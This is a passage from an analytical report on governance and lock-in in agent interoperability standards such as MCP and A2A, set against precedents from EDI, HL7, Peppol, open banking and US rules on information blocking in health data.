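In 2017 the British competition authority ordered the nine largest current-account providers to fund a new organization that would write one specification, and then to use that specification. Banks, outside firms and consumer representatives took part in the drafting, but an independent trustee could decide when they failed to agree. The authority could enforce the result, so the order put most of the five powers in one arrangement. More than 10 million people and businesses were using the system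 by 2024.

EU rules required an interface but didn't specify its format, so groups of banks wrote their own specifications. One group wrote a Europe-wide specification, and others wrote theirs in France and Poland. The Europe-wide specification left many choices to each bank, so connecting to two banks that followed it could still require different code. Companies such as Tink and TrueLayer grew by building connections to many banks and selling access to them as one service.

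The comparison is useful because the legal duty was much the same in both places. It is imperfect because nine banks held the great majority of British accounts, while the EU has thousands of banks, many national payment systems and no single regulator that could have appointed a trustee. Still, a duty to give access led banks to build interfaces, but not a common one. A government that required firms to give customers' AI agents access, but named no protocol, should expect the same result.

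### What the Agentic AI Foundation controls

The Linux Foundation formed the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP, the payments company Block an agent program called goose, and OpenAI AGENTS.md, a convention for giving instructions to coding agents. The foundation had ten projects by October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba contributed the latest four, according to Vaughan-Nichols' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects* (2026).

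Votes on the foundation's board depend on dues. The Agentic AI Foundation charges a platinum member $350,000, or $370,000 if it has not yet joined the Linux Foundation, and guarantees it a board seat. All eight platinum places are taken. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) listed the platinum members at launch as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gold members pay $200,000 each and together elect one board member. At list prices, the 18 gold members at launch would have paid a total of $3.6 million for that one seat, compared with $2.8 million from the platinum members for their eight. Silver members that already belong to the Linux Foundation pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on their size. Nonprofits, universities and government bodies can join as associates for free, without a vote.

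The eight platinum members also fill the Technical Committee, which reviews proposals for new projects. Each has one representative on the committee, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). Nalley, who works for Amazon Web Services, chairs the board. Observers can attend the committee's meetings, and members of every level can join the seven working groups, which cover topics such as agentic commerce, security, and identity and trust.

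But the board can't rewrite MCP. When Anthropic donated the protocol, its maintainers said the board would decide on budgets, strategic investments, recruitment and new projects, while each project kept control of its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A platinum member's $350,000 therefore buys a say in which protocols the foundation supports, but no vote on MCP's specification.

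Under rules from July 2025, anyone can file a Specification Enhancement Proposal to change the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a group of core maintainers meets every two weeks to vote. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. Members serve as individuals, and companies have no seats, according to MCP's governance page. Only lead maintainers can propose changes to these rules. An amendment then needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from the Linux Foundation's project company.

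Both lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work at Anthropic. Delimarsky became a lead in April 2026, four months after Anthropic gave the protocol away. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced his promotion and the addition of Clare Liguori, an Amazon engineer, to the core maintainers. Another core maintainer works at OpenAI. Even if all the other core maintainers wanted to end the veto, they couldn't vote on it unless a lead maintainer proposed the change.

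Agent2Agent (A2A) gives the seats on its Technical Steering Committee to companies. Its governance file lists eight, each with one vote: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Half the members make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, so three companies can pass a decision if only four attend. A vote held without a meeting needs five companies in favor.

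IBM got its seat on the A2A committee when it gave up a rival protocol. It had launched the Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025 and merged it into A2A that August. In *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*, Blair and Segal (2025) announced that IBM's team would wind down the protocol, contribute its technology to A2A and help users migrate. Kate Blair, who had led the work at IBM, joined the committee. Because the merger came early, IBM only had to move users it had gained over a few months. Hospitals that had spent years on version 2 faced much higher switching costs.

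### How neutral the foundation is

A2A moved from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio into the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. In its announcement, the foundation argued that a group like A2A's supporters, which includes direct competitors, "only holds together under governance that no single participant controls". Mazin Gilbert, the foundation's director, told Axios (*Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*) that companies want "the whole stack to be open", not just one protocol. Forkast reports that the move did not merge A2A with MCP and that each project kept its own steering group.

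The projects share out the five powers in quite different ways from the older standards.

| Standard | Who can propose | Who decides | Who mainly pays | Who can oblige firms to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHIR | Anyone | HL7 ballots | HL7 members | Governments |
| Peppol | OpenPeppol members | OpenPeppol's committees | OpenPeppol members | Governments |
| UK open banking | Banks, outside firms, consumer representatives | A trustee, if they disagree | Nine largest banks | The competition authority |
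| MCP | Anyone | Core maintainers, subject to the leads' veto | Foundation members and maintainers' employers | No one |
| A2A | Anyone | Eight companies | Foundation members and contributors' employers | No one |

The claim that no single participant controls the protocol is true of A2A, where Google has one vote in eight, but not of MCP. Two Anthropic employees make the final decisions on MCP, though they formally act as individuals.

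In practice, Anthropic's influence has limits. MCP's Apache 2.0 license lets anyone copy and change the specification. It also includes a patent license from each contributor, but not from firms that never contributed. If the lead maintainers favored Anthropic too openly, Microsoft or Google could publish a copy under another name and build it into products that many developers already use. That possibility can restrain the maintainers even if no one acts on it. There is also some evidence of cooperation. In January 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released a shared extension, drawing on OpenAI's own software, that lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation. Nalley credits the foundation's neutral structure for this, although OpenAI had adopted MCP before the foundation existed.

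The foundation seems less neutral between sellers and users of agents. All eight companies on A2A's committee sell software, cloud services or equipment, like the vendors in the mortgage study. No hospital, distributor or carrier has a seat, although those firms, the counterparts of the study's lenders, will have to settle what an order means. Users are better represented in the wider foundation, where JPMorgan Chase, American Express and Royal Bank of Canada are gold members, but that level gives a bank only a share of one board seat and no say over A2A's text.

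A2A's committee may soon change. Its founding companies agreed to decide on a permanent makeup, perhaps by election, to take effect 18 months after the project began or at another time they choose. If the project began when A2A joined the Linux Foundation in June 2025, the 18 months end in late December 2026.

Other organizations are working on the same problems. Cisco's AGNTCY project, which covers finding and identifying agents, also moved to the Linux Foundation. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic protocols, individuals debate on public mailing lists until a chair judges that they roughly agree. The IETF has no company members and takes no formal votes. Its Web Bot Auth group is writing a method for automated visitors to identify themselves to websites. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many web standards, has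 a community group on agent protocols that anyone can join, but community groups can't issue official W3C standards.

Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between the two bodies' work than expected, as groups with "AI" in their names were often solving different problems. This doesn't settle who would resolve a conflict between standards. For example, the IETF's method for identifying automated visitors and A2A's signed cards could link the same agent to different owners, and no body has authority over both.

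### NIST's initiative

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. It plans to host meetings, write voluntary guidelines to inform industry-written standards, reduce barriers to interoperable protocols, and research agent identity and security (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). Alongside the initiative, the National Science Foundation funds work on the security of open-source projects. NIST doesn't write the protocols and can't require private firms to use them. In October 2026 it joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an associate, the non-voting membership level.

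A voluntary guideline can become hard to refuse. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes how firms adopt NIST's guidance, customers come to expect it, regulators copy it into their own requirements, and lawyers cite it in court as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 went through part of this process. It was explicitly voluntary, yet within 18 months it appeared in executive orders, state laws and federal purchasing requirements.

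The risk framework covers what organizations should manage, not how their computers should communicate. A regulator can easily cite advice that firms should record what their agents do, but under HIPAA, regulators had to pick X12's formats by name. NIST's guidance may therefore lead hospitals to keep better logs long before it determines whether their agents use MCP or A2A. Buyers may settle that choice sooner. National Law Review also reports that companies have increasingly asked for MCP compliance when inviting bids, which is Chrysler's method on a smaller scale.

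### Rules that agents can express

An IETF group is working on ways for publishers to state whether AI companies may use their pages for training. Its method will let publishers express a preference but won't check whether anyone respects it. A protocol can also lack any way to express or enforce a rule.

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, tested five protocols for rules of this kind. They were interested in groups of agents that decide something together, and they give the example of five agents judging whether a proposed computer system meets compliance requirements. From writing on organizations, earlier research on groups of agents and regulatory standards, they derived six things such a group needs from a protocol:

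- **Membership.** A moderator admits a security reviewer to the group and gives it a role.
- **Deliberation.** The reviewer challenges another agent's claim because it comes without evidence.
- **Voting.** The agents cast votes that stay sealed until everyone has voted.
- **Dissent preservation.** The final record keeps the reviewer's objection even though the others outvoted it.
- **Human escalation.** The decision goes to a vice president if the agents' average confidence falls below 0.6.
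- **Audit and replay.** Every step leaves a tamper-evident record, so that someone can reconstruct the decision later.

Kang and Diponegoro read each specification as it stood in June 2026. They marked an item "supported" if the text met the full definition, "partial" if it met some of it and "absent" otherwise. Supported items score two points and partial items score one, so the maximum is 12.

| Protocol | Purpose | Items marked partial | Score out of 12 |
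|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Access to tools | Audit | 1 |
| A2A | Delegating tasks | Membership | 1 |
| Agent Communication Protocol (IBM) | Structured messages | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| Agent Network Protocol | Routing messages between agents | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Trust records on the Ethereum blockchain | Membership, audit | 2 |

None of the 30 marks is "supported", and 24 are "absent". Voting, dissent preservation and human escalation are missing from every protocol. Any of the protocols can carry a vote as ordinary text, but the receiving software can't recognize it as a vote or reject a second one from the same agent.

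Some of the scores look out of date or too strict. One of the two highest went to IBM's protocol, which had merged into A2A ten months earlier and which its developers had been winding down. MCP earned its single point partly because its sessions kept a connection's state, but the July 2026 version dropped those sessions. A2A's zero for human escalation seems too strict, because a task can pause in "input required" or "auth required" until someone supplies what is missing. This gives an agent a way to bring in a person but doesn't specify when it must, which fits Kang and Diponegoro's definition of "partial".

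More importantly, firms that trade with each other may not need all six of these things from a protocol. The hospital and its distributor have no reason to vote on anything, but they do need a way to bring in a person when an order looks odd, and a record of what happened that both sides accept. A protocol could score 8 by supporting everything except those two, so an average across the six items is a poor measure of A2A's fitness for purchasing.

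Firms can also put such rules outside the protocol. Peppol's message formats would score close to zero on this test, yet OpenPeppol admits service providers, tests them and can expel them, because its rules are in contracts and certificates. Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that systems of rules can work without support in a protocol. They object that each application then has to build its own system, and that these systems won't work together. Firms moved from private formats to X12 because of the same worry.

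A trade body could add the missing rules to A2A as extensions. Kang and Diponegoro found four official example extensions, for purposes such as tracing requests and adding timestamps, but no extension for any of the six items. They expected the gap could narrow significantly within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027). Their main precedent is ERC-8004, which added reputation records about six months after researchers pointed out that the protocols lacked them. A single team drafted that blockchain specification, whereas an escalation rule for medical orders would need hospitals and distributors to agree on when a person has to step in.

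## Lock-in under an open standard

A hospital whose distributors all accept the same order format can still find it expensive to switch to another supplier of purchasing software. It has to retrain staff, reconnect to each distributor and move its records, and it may pay two suppliers for some months during the change. Economists call these expenses switching costs. Lock-in occurs when they are so high that a customer stays with a worse supplier.

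Suppose the hospital pays $50,000 a year for its software, a rival offers an equivalent for $40,000, and moving would cost $60,000. Over a three-year contract the hospital would save $30,000 and spend $60,000, so it stays. Its supplier could charge up to $60,000 a year before leaving would save the hospital money. The largest yearly premium a supplier can charge over a rival's price is the switching cost divided by the number of years the customer has to recover it, here $60,000 / 3 = $20,000.

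If both suppliers adopt an open format, and converting data made up $15,000 of the switching cost, that cost falls to $45,000 and the largest premium falls to $15,000. The hospital is better protected from a price rise, but it still stays with the more expensive supplier.

High switching costs don't always raise the total a customer pays, since a supplier that expects to keep a customer for years may discount the first contract to win the business. Samuele Marro and Philip Torr note in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that economists disagree about whether lower switching costs generally strengthen competition, although studies of online platforms have linked the two. Either way, a customer is in the best position to bargain before it depends on the supplier.

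### What an open format leaves in private hands

A supplier can add private extensions to an open standard. HL7 version 2, for example, lets a vendor define its own message segments, whose names start with Z. A message with a Z segment is valid, but a rival's system can't interpret the segment without the vendor's documentation. A2A's extensions would cause the same problem if one large vendor wrote its own unit-code extension and didn't publish the details.

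Even without changing a standard's messages, a supplier can charge for carrying them or run the directory firms use to find each other. Certification can also protect established suppliers. If customers may buy only certified software, a new company has to pay for testing before its first sale.

Finally, a standard rarely covers everything a customer has stored. Certified US health record systems must now offer a FHIR interface, but ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule from the federal office that runs the certification program, still lists access beyond read-only and a wider range of data among its future aims. An outside program that needs either one depends on the record vendor's cooperation.

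### The networks that carried EDI messages

In the 1980s and 1990s, most firms that used EDI sent their messages through private companies called value-added networks. Each firm had an electronic mailbox. The network held a hospital's order in the distributor's mailbox until the distributor's computer collected it, and recorded the delivery. A small distributor therefore needed one connection instead of one for each customer.

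Networks commonly charged a subscription plus a fee based on the number of characters sent. At 25 cents per 1,000 characters, for example, a distributor exchanging 20,000 documents a month, averaging 1,500 characters each, would pay fees of $7,500 a month, or $90,000 a year, to move about 30 megabytes of data each month.

The distributor could take its X12 files to a cheaper network because nobody owned the format, but it couldn't take its mailbox. Every customer would have to change the address it sent orders to, and would often want to exchange test messages first. If that took two hours for each of 200 customers, the move would take 400 hours of work, mostly by firms that gained nothing from it. Orders sent to the old mailbox by mistake might also go unread.

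A method called AS2 lets firms bypass the networks by sending the same X12 messages directly to each other over the internet, with encryption and a signed receipt. Walmart told its suppliers to adopt it in 2002, which made it worthwhile for thousands of firms at once. But a supplier that moved its Walmart orders to AS2 usually still had other customers on the old networks, so it had to pay for both.

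Peppol's designers dealt with the mailbox problem by making a firm's directory identifier belong to the firm. The identifier is often the firm's tax or company registration number. When the firm changes service provider, the new provider takes over the directory entry, and the firm's trading partners don't have to do anything.

### The cost of leaving EDI

AS2 changed only how firms sent X12 messages. To adopt newer standards such as ebXML, firms also had to change the messages themselves, and those with the most EDI experience had the least reason to switch.

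Suppose a new internet standard would bring a firm benefits worth 100 and cost 40 to install. A firm that still uses paper gains 60 by adopting it. A firm that already gets 80 from EDI would get only 20 more for the same 40, so it keeps EDI, even though it would have chosen the new standard if it were starting from nothing. The EDI user's cost is probably higher than 40, because it has to run both systems until its last partner moves. It also has to find and rebuild years of small agreements about units and catalog numbers contained in its old connections.

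Hospitals faced the same comparison when HL7 asked them to replace working version 2 interfaces with version 3. A firm that starts using agents today has much less to abandon, so it can choose among suppliers cheaply now but may not be able to in a few years.

### Information blocking by record vendors

American hospitals are the best-measured case of lock-in because Congress outlawed some ways of holding on to a customer's data. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits information blocking, which TechTarget summarizes as interfering with, preventing or materially discouraging the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. Since April 2021, the prohibition has applied to care providers, developers of certified record systems, and the networks and exchanges that pass records between them.

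The definition is about conduct, so a vendor that supports FHIR perfectly can still break the law by making the interface unreasonably expensive. Regulators initially wrote eight exceptions, including ones for protecting privacy and recovering reasonable costs. Whether a particular refusal or fee is illegal depends on the facts of the case.

The federal health technology office, ONC, has surveyed health information exchanges, the organizations that pass records among a region's hospitals, clinics and nursing homes. In 2019, 89 exchanges responded, and 91% of those that answered the questions on information blocking reported a possible instance of it. In 2025, 77 responded, and the share was 71%. The share reporting possible blocking by developers of record systems fell from 91% to 62%, and the share reporting it by hospitals fell from 58% to 49%.

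In a separate survey by their trade association, 42% of hospitals perceived possible information blocking by someone in 2021, in a sample that TechTarget puts at 2,092 hospitals. ONC's *Trends in Hospital Leaders' Perceptions of Information Blocking* (2026) reports that the share fell to 19% in 2025. Hospitals probably report less blocking than exchanges do because an exchange deals with many organizations, and trouble with one is enough for it to report blocking.

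Both surveys asked which practices the developers of record systems used:

| Practice by record-system developers | Exchanges, 2019 | Exchanges, 2023 | Exchanges, 2025 | Hospitals, 2021 | Hospitals, 2023 | Hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, including unreasonable fees | 81% | 60% | 59% | 28% | 24% | 22% |
| Artificial barriers | 65% | 49% | 40% | 19% | 16% | 12% |
| Contract terms | 51% | 43% | 30% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
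| Refusal to exchange | 52% | 32% | 27% | 10% | 11% | 7% |

Price ranked first among the four practices in every year of both surveys. It barely changed between 2023 and 2025, while the other three kept declining. This would be expected if a common interface and a legal ban make it harder for vendors to refuse a request outright but leave them free to set a price for it. In both 2019 and 2025, about 30% of the exchanges that had trouble with developers called it routine.

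These are perceptions that no court has tested. As with HIPAA, there is no exempt group for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the decline the law caused. The FHIR requirement and better software may have caused some of it.

Formal complaints, by contrast, name care providers more often than vendors. As of 31 August 2025, 1,062 claims named a care provider and 215 named a certified developer, according to ASTP (2025), as ONC was then called. Patients filed 785 claims, far more than any other group, and they deal with their doctor's office, not its software vendor. In ONC's surveys, 97% of hospitals and 92% of exchanges said they never or rarely report possible blocking to the government. A hospital that depends on a vendor has a reason not to complain about it, so the complaints probably understate the vendors' share of the blocking.

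### The rules in late 2026

For two years after the ban took effect, the government had no procedure for fining anyone. A 2023 rule then let the health department's inspector general fine developers and networks up to $1 million per violation. The department began an enforcement drive in September 2025, with more staff and money for investigations, according to HIPAA Journal. By February 2026 ONC had received more than 1,700 claims, and it announced that month that it had begun sending developers letters about possible violations. The letters can lead to a correction plan, loss of certification, or referral to the inspector general for a fine, but they aren't penalties themselves, according to the Sequoia Project, a nonprofit that works on health data exchange. Losing certification might hurt a vendor more than a fine, because many hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in their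 Medicare payments.

In December 2025 the government proposed a rule known as HTI-5. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the rule would have defined "access" and "use" of health information to include automated means, "including, without limitation, autonomous AI systems". Under that wording, a vendor could not have argued that the ban protects only people and conventional software.

The proposal would also have removed or narrowed several exceptions. According to National Law Review, one of those marked for removal lets a vendor refuse an outside company that wants to modify records. This exception matters for agents because an agent that can read a chart but not update it can only advise a nurse, who then has to type in the change.

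Vendors of record systems objected. Innovaccer's *HTI-5 and the Future of Health Data Infrastructure* describes them as wanting the power to limit which technologies connect to their platforms and on what terms. Innovaccer sells health data software and would benefit from easier access, so its account is partisan. The vendors' concern is also partly about protecting sensitive records, and the largest vendor, Epic, has sued a health information network over alleged misuse of them.

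ONC published the HTI-5 final rule on 28 October 2026 without the information blocking changes. The vendors' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed the delay, saying it would allow time for further consideration. ONC did cut 14 certification criteria and revise seven (Vaidya, 2026). Projected savings are $1.5 billion (Landi, 2026). Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December.

Cheaper certification should help new vendors enter the market, which reduces one source of lock-in, but the rule does not change fees or the treatment of agents. The general ban still covers access, exchange and use without limiting them to people, and according to LexBlog, ONC has also issued guidance on access by automated technologies. A hospital whose vendor shuts out its agent can still complain, but it has to argue from the general definition. The vendor can also rely on exceptions that the proposal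 would have removed.

ONC expects agents to connect. The final rule's introduction anticipates products that combine FHIR with MCP, and ONC's *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT* describes using A2A alongside them for work across organizations. But the same guidance leaves each implementer to decide whether an agent may write to a record or only read it.

### What a customer can take to another agent supplier

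After two years with one supplier's purchasing agent, the hospital will have built up more than order files. Some of it would be easy to move.

| Part of the service | In the hospital's case | What makes it hard to move |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Ask a buyer before ordering a substitute" | Little, since they are text, but another model may follow them differently |
| Skills | A packaged procedure for comparing three quotations | It may call tools that only the old supplier offers |
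| Memory | One distributor's "40" has twice meant cases | The supplier stores it, perhaps in a form only its agent can use |
| Permissions | The $40,000 monthly limit and credentials at 30 distributors | Each distributor has to approve the new agent |
| Reputation | 600 orders without a dispute | It may belong to the supplier's identifier |
| Directory listing | A place in a registry that distributors search | Whoever runs the registry controls it |

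(Skills here are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a task, unlike the skills listed on an A2A card.)

Memory is the part that grows most with use. A new agent could relearn that the distributor's "40" may mean cases, but the hospital might first have to receive another 360 surplus boxes. Permissions shouldn't be portable like documents, because anyone who copied the old agent's credentials could place orders. The hospital needs a quick way to cancel one agent's credentials and issue new ones.

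The hospital can protect its reputation and listings by owning the address they are tied to. If its A2A agent card is on its own web domain, the hospital can change agent suppliers and distributors will find the new agent in the same place, much as a firm on Peppol keeps its identifier when it changes providers. If the card is on the supplier's domain, the supplier controls the hospital's address, as with an EDI mailbox.

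In December 2026 Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft and the document-software company Notion published a joint letter under the name Interoperable Context. They commit to expand support for standards that let customers move information between AI tools, adopt existing standards where there are any, and develop others together. Their examples are knowledge bases, plugins, skills, instructions, and documents that one agent creates and another can use. They name MCP and AGENTS.md among the standards that already make some of this possible.

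The letter allows exceptions. Under it, users and platforms "may reasonably expect" conversation histories, memories and personalization to stay private within an agent or platform, and providers may need to protect information about their models. The letter does not cover permissions, reputation or directory listings. The companies set no dates and no test that customers could use to check whether they have kept their promises. The supporters listed on 7 December did not include Anthropic or Google, which created the two main agent protocols.

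The exceptions are hard to reconcile with the companies' own explanation of why context matters. They describe context as habits and preferences, trusted sources, and what a good email looks like. A supplier's agent mostly learns these things by working with a customer and keeps them in its memory. Privacy is a good reason to withhold those memories from other companies, but not from the customer, who could ask for an export and decide who sees it. As the letter stands, the companies promise to make portable mainly what customers wrote or can store themselves, while the context that would be hardest to rebuild may stay with the supplier.

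### Whether agents end lock-in

A more optimistic argument is that customers won't need such promises, because an agent can connect any two systems whether or not their owners cooperate. Marro and Torr make the fullest case for this. They call the result universal interoperability, and they think it could restore competition in markets that closed platforms now dominate. The argument needs six premises:

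1. Platforms keep their customers mainly because connecting a new service takes custom work.
2. An agent can do that work for any interface.
3. The work costs almost nothing.
4. The connections are reliable enough to depend on.
5. The platform can't keep the agent out.
6. The agent's supplier doesn't become the new gatekeeper.

Marro and Torr treat reliability, legal uncertainty and dependence on the agent's supplier as serious risks that engineers and regulators can manage, so they don't claim that all six already hold.

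Custom work is only part of the cost of switching, accounting for $15,000 of the $60,000 in the opening example. Retraining, new contracts and distributors' approvals made up much of the rest, and an agent that translates formats does little to help with those approvals. Marro and Torr also acknowledge that some platforms stay closed for strategic reasons.

The claim about capability is the strongest. Agents can read an interface's technical description and write code to call it, and where no such interface exists they can click through the screens made for people. A platform can therefore no longer rely on an awkward interface to keep software out. On WebArena, which tests agents on tasks on realistic websites, the best success rate rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%.

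An agent can write in an afternoon what once took an engineer weeks, and the code can then run many times without a model. A small clinic can then afford connections it could never have paid for before. But an agent doesn't reduce the platform's fees. Price was the most common complaint about record vendors in both ONC surveys, and Marro and Torr accept that agents should pay the same charges as other software. The hospital and each distributor also still have to agree on what a case is, even if the code costs little.

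Some failures are invisible, which makes reliability harder to judge from a success rate. An agent can wrongly match two fields or drop one that matters, and the order still goes through. If this happened once in 200 orders, a hospital that places 600 a month would get three wrong deliveries and wouldn't know which three to check. Having the agent write code that a person tests once is safer than having it interpret each order, although a change to the distributor's website can break that code too. Measuring how accurately models translate between formats requires tests of whether they preserve meaning, but even an accurate model can't recover a unit of measure that the sender left out.

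The argument is weakest on the right to connect. Many platforms prohibit automated access in their terms of service. Platforms can also use technical defenses, such as Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, which leads suspected AI crawlers through pages of nonsense. Or they can sue, as Amazon did over the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent. A hospital might risk a blocked account to download a price list, but it can't depend on ordering infusion sets through a connection that the distributor could cut off at any time.

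The law gives a firmer right in some markets. The European Union has open banking rules and also requires the largest messaging services to connect with smaller ones, and the US information blocking rules do something similar for medical records. Each right covers one sector and took years of lawmaking. HTI-5 shows how slowly such rights reach agents, even where the law already favors access. Marro and Torr reply that agents can help customers while regulators catch up. That is a fair point for a person who wants to export their own data, but it is less useful to a firm that needs the same connection to work every day for ten years.

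The agent's supplier remains a possible source of lock-in. If every connection between the hospital and its distributors runs through one company's model, that company can raise its price or steer orders toward distributors that pay it. Marro and Torr recognize that lock-in may move from the platform's interface to the model and the software around it. They recommend open-source models and agent software, and logs of which services an agent considered and why it chose one.

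How hard it is to change models depends on how the hospital uses the agent. The hospital can keep its connection code when it changes models if the agent wrote that code for the hospital to store and test, but it has to start again if the agent did each translation as it went and stored each distributor's quirks in the supplier's service. A hospital can avoid starting again by keeping copies of its connection code, instructions and unit corrections on its own systems from the first order, when the supplier still wants its business and has little reason to refuse.

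## Ambiguous meaning and conformance tests

The hospital's record of unit corrections protects it only when it deals with distributors whose habits it already knows. With a new distributor, it has to rely on the order itself, and software can check less of an order than its users may assume. A program parses a message by splitting it into fields and confirming that each field follows the format. Two firms read a message alike if both would act on it in the same way. Conformance, or passing a specification's tests, mostly shows that a system's messages parse and shows less about whether two firms would read them alike.

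### Two valid order lines

X12's *Example 02* is an aerospace firm's order for 25 units of a part. Its order line is `PO1*1*25*EA*36*PE*MG*XYZ-1234~`. After the quantity, unit (EA, for "each") and price come the basis of the price (PE, for "price per each") and a part number, with the code MG in front of it to show that the manufacturer assigned it. The hospital's order for infusion sets has the same structure:

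`PO1*1*40*BX*90*PE*MG*INF-200~`

If the hospital's software inserts the code for a case, the line becomes:

`PO1*1*40*CA*90*PE*MG*INF-200~`

Both lines are valid. TrueCommerce's *PO1*, a field list for this line, requires a unit of exactly two characters, and BX and CA are both on X12's code list. The format has no rule that links a unit to a product, so no format checker can detect that the hospital wanted boxes. The code PE doesn't help either, because "each" could mean each case or each box inside it. If a case holds ten boxes, the line with CA orders 400 boxes, and the bill could be $3,600 or $36,000.

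An order can carry the wrong unit code even if no one mistypes it, because purchasing software looks up the code in a table that may itself contain an error. Infor, which sells such software to hospitals, documents a substitution table that converts its "buy unit of measure" into X12's codes. A clerk might enter CA, the code for case, next to "box" in that table.

An order line can also leave out the unit. X12 requires a quantity on any line with a unit code, but a line with a quantity doesn't need a unit code. This rule appears in Boeing's supplier guide, which the EDI software company Stedi has published online. So `PO1*1*40**90~` is valid too, and it contains about as much information as the agent's order that the distributor misread.

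Repeating information gives the receiver something to compare. X12's sample order ends with a total of $900, which matches 25 units at $36. If the hospital's order asked for 40 cases but gave a total of $3,600, a distributor that charges $900 a case could see that something was wrong. 3M's *850 Purchase Order* (2024) requires the unit code in the delivery schedule to match the one in the order line. This catches an error in one of the two codes, but not an error in the substitution table, because both codes come from that table.

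Repeated information can also be inconsistent. The last line of X12's sample order correctly gives the number of segments (lines) in the message as 15, but the plain-language explanation beside it gives 14. A program would therefore use a different number from a person reading the explanation.

### How ambiguity gets into a valid message

Standards committees often make a field optional because some members' systems don't record the data. A receiver that finds the field empty can't tell whether the sender didn't know the value, knew it and left it out, or uses software that never fills the field. For example, if a prescription has no timing, the pharmacy's system can't create reminders, and the pharmacy can't tell whether the doctor specified a time.

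HL7 version 2 also allows private segments, which cause a different problem. Suppose a laboratory reports a high potassium level in standard segments but puts a warning that the sample was damaged in a private segment called ZQC. Damaged blood cells release potassium, so the warning changes what the result means. But a receiving system normally skips segments it doesn't recognize, so the doctor sees only the high number.

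Federal rules forbid insurers to add fields to the claim formats that HIPAA requires or to change what a field means. But insurers can still decide how to use the formats' options, and they publish these choices in companion guides. One insurer might want a patient's membership number with its letter prefix and another without it. A clinic that bills 30 insurers may have to follow 30 guides for one format. In 2010 Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services to adopt common operating rules to reduce such differences.

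Shared vocabularies add a translation step in which people can make mistakes. Each laboratory has its own names for its tests, and someone has to match those names to a common list such as LOINC, which assigns a code to each kind of measurement. LOINC has one code for blood glucose by weight and another for glucose by number of molecules. A normal result of 5.5 millimoles per liter equals about 99 milligrams per deciliter. If the laboratory chose the weight code and its message omitted the unit, the receiver would read the result as 5.5 milligrams per deciliter, a level low enough to put a patient in a coma.

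People often notice errors like that because the number is absurd. *Assessing the practice of data quality evaluation* describes a research network in Florida where some members sent patients' heights in centimeters although the shared format required inches. A person 170 centimeters tall would have appeared more than 14 feet tall, and the researchers found the cause after seeing implausible averages. The same check would not catch the hospital's order, because a large hospital might well want 40 cases.

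### What researchers found in certified record systems

Under HITECH, the US government paid hospitals only for certified record systems. From 2014, those systems had to produce patient summaries in an HL7 format called C-CDA. Each section of a C-CDA document holds text for people to read and coded entries for software, usually about the same facts.

D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues (2014), in *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?*, examined whether another system could use these documents "without prior negotiation". They contacted 107 organizations and collected 91 documents from 21 products, 17 of which were certified by the end of 2013. For each product, they inspected the document with the most data by hand, checking seven kinds of information, including allergies, medications and test results. They counted each problem once per kind of information in a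 document, however often it recurred.

They recorded 615 errors and variations, or about 29 per document:

| Type of problem | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optional data included or left out | 161 | No code to show whether a test result was normal |
| Wrong, outdated or missing codes | 142 | The code for penicillin next to the word "codeine" |
| Data in the wrong place or badly labeled | 110 | A vaccine listed among test results |
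| Wrong values | 97 | A dose of "40 mg" where the drug code called for "1" tablet |
| Same fact expressed differently | 52 | "Every day" expressed in hours or in days |
| Poor links between text and coded entries | 45 | A reaction (cough) without its cause (aspirin) |
| Other | 8 | |

Many of the 615 problems are choices that the standard allows, such as leaving out an optional code, but they can still stop a receiver's software from using the record. Medications had the most problems (125) and smoking status the fewest (33).

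The researchers also ran the 21 documents through the official validator used for certification and through a scorecard that one of them, Joshua Mandel, had written to check codes and units. Ten documents passed the validator without errors, so at least seven of the 17 certified products had supplied one that failed. Those vendors may have submitted different documents for certification. Scores on the scorecard averaged 63%, ranged from 23% to 100%, and had practically no correlation with the validator's results. The researchers expected this because the tools check different things, but it means a hospital could learn almost nothing from a validator pass about whether another hospital's software would understand the codes.

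Several vendors said they had focused more on passing the validator than on what doctors needed from the data. One drug allergy entry, for instance, named "aspirin 81 mg oral tablet". The code was valid, but the patient is allergic to aspirin itself, and software that looks for an exact match would miss the danger of a larger tablet. Almost all of these vendors also complained of unclear guidance and too few examples to copy.

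The vendors in the sample volunteered, invented their own patients and sent documents from test systems, so the sample didn't show the effects of hospitals' own setups. D'Amore and colleagues thought that real documents would have more problems. They also couldn't see how the products handled incoming documents, and good importing software might have repaired some of the differences. For example, a short program could convert the 12 ways they found of writing a telephone number to one format.

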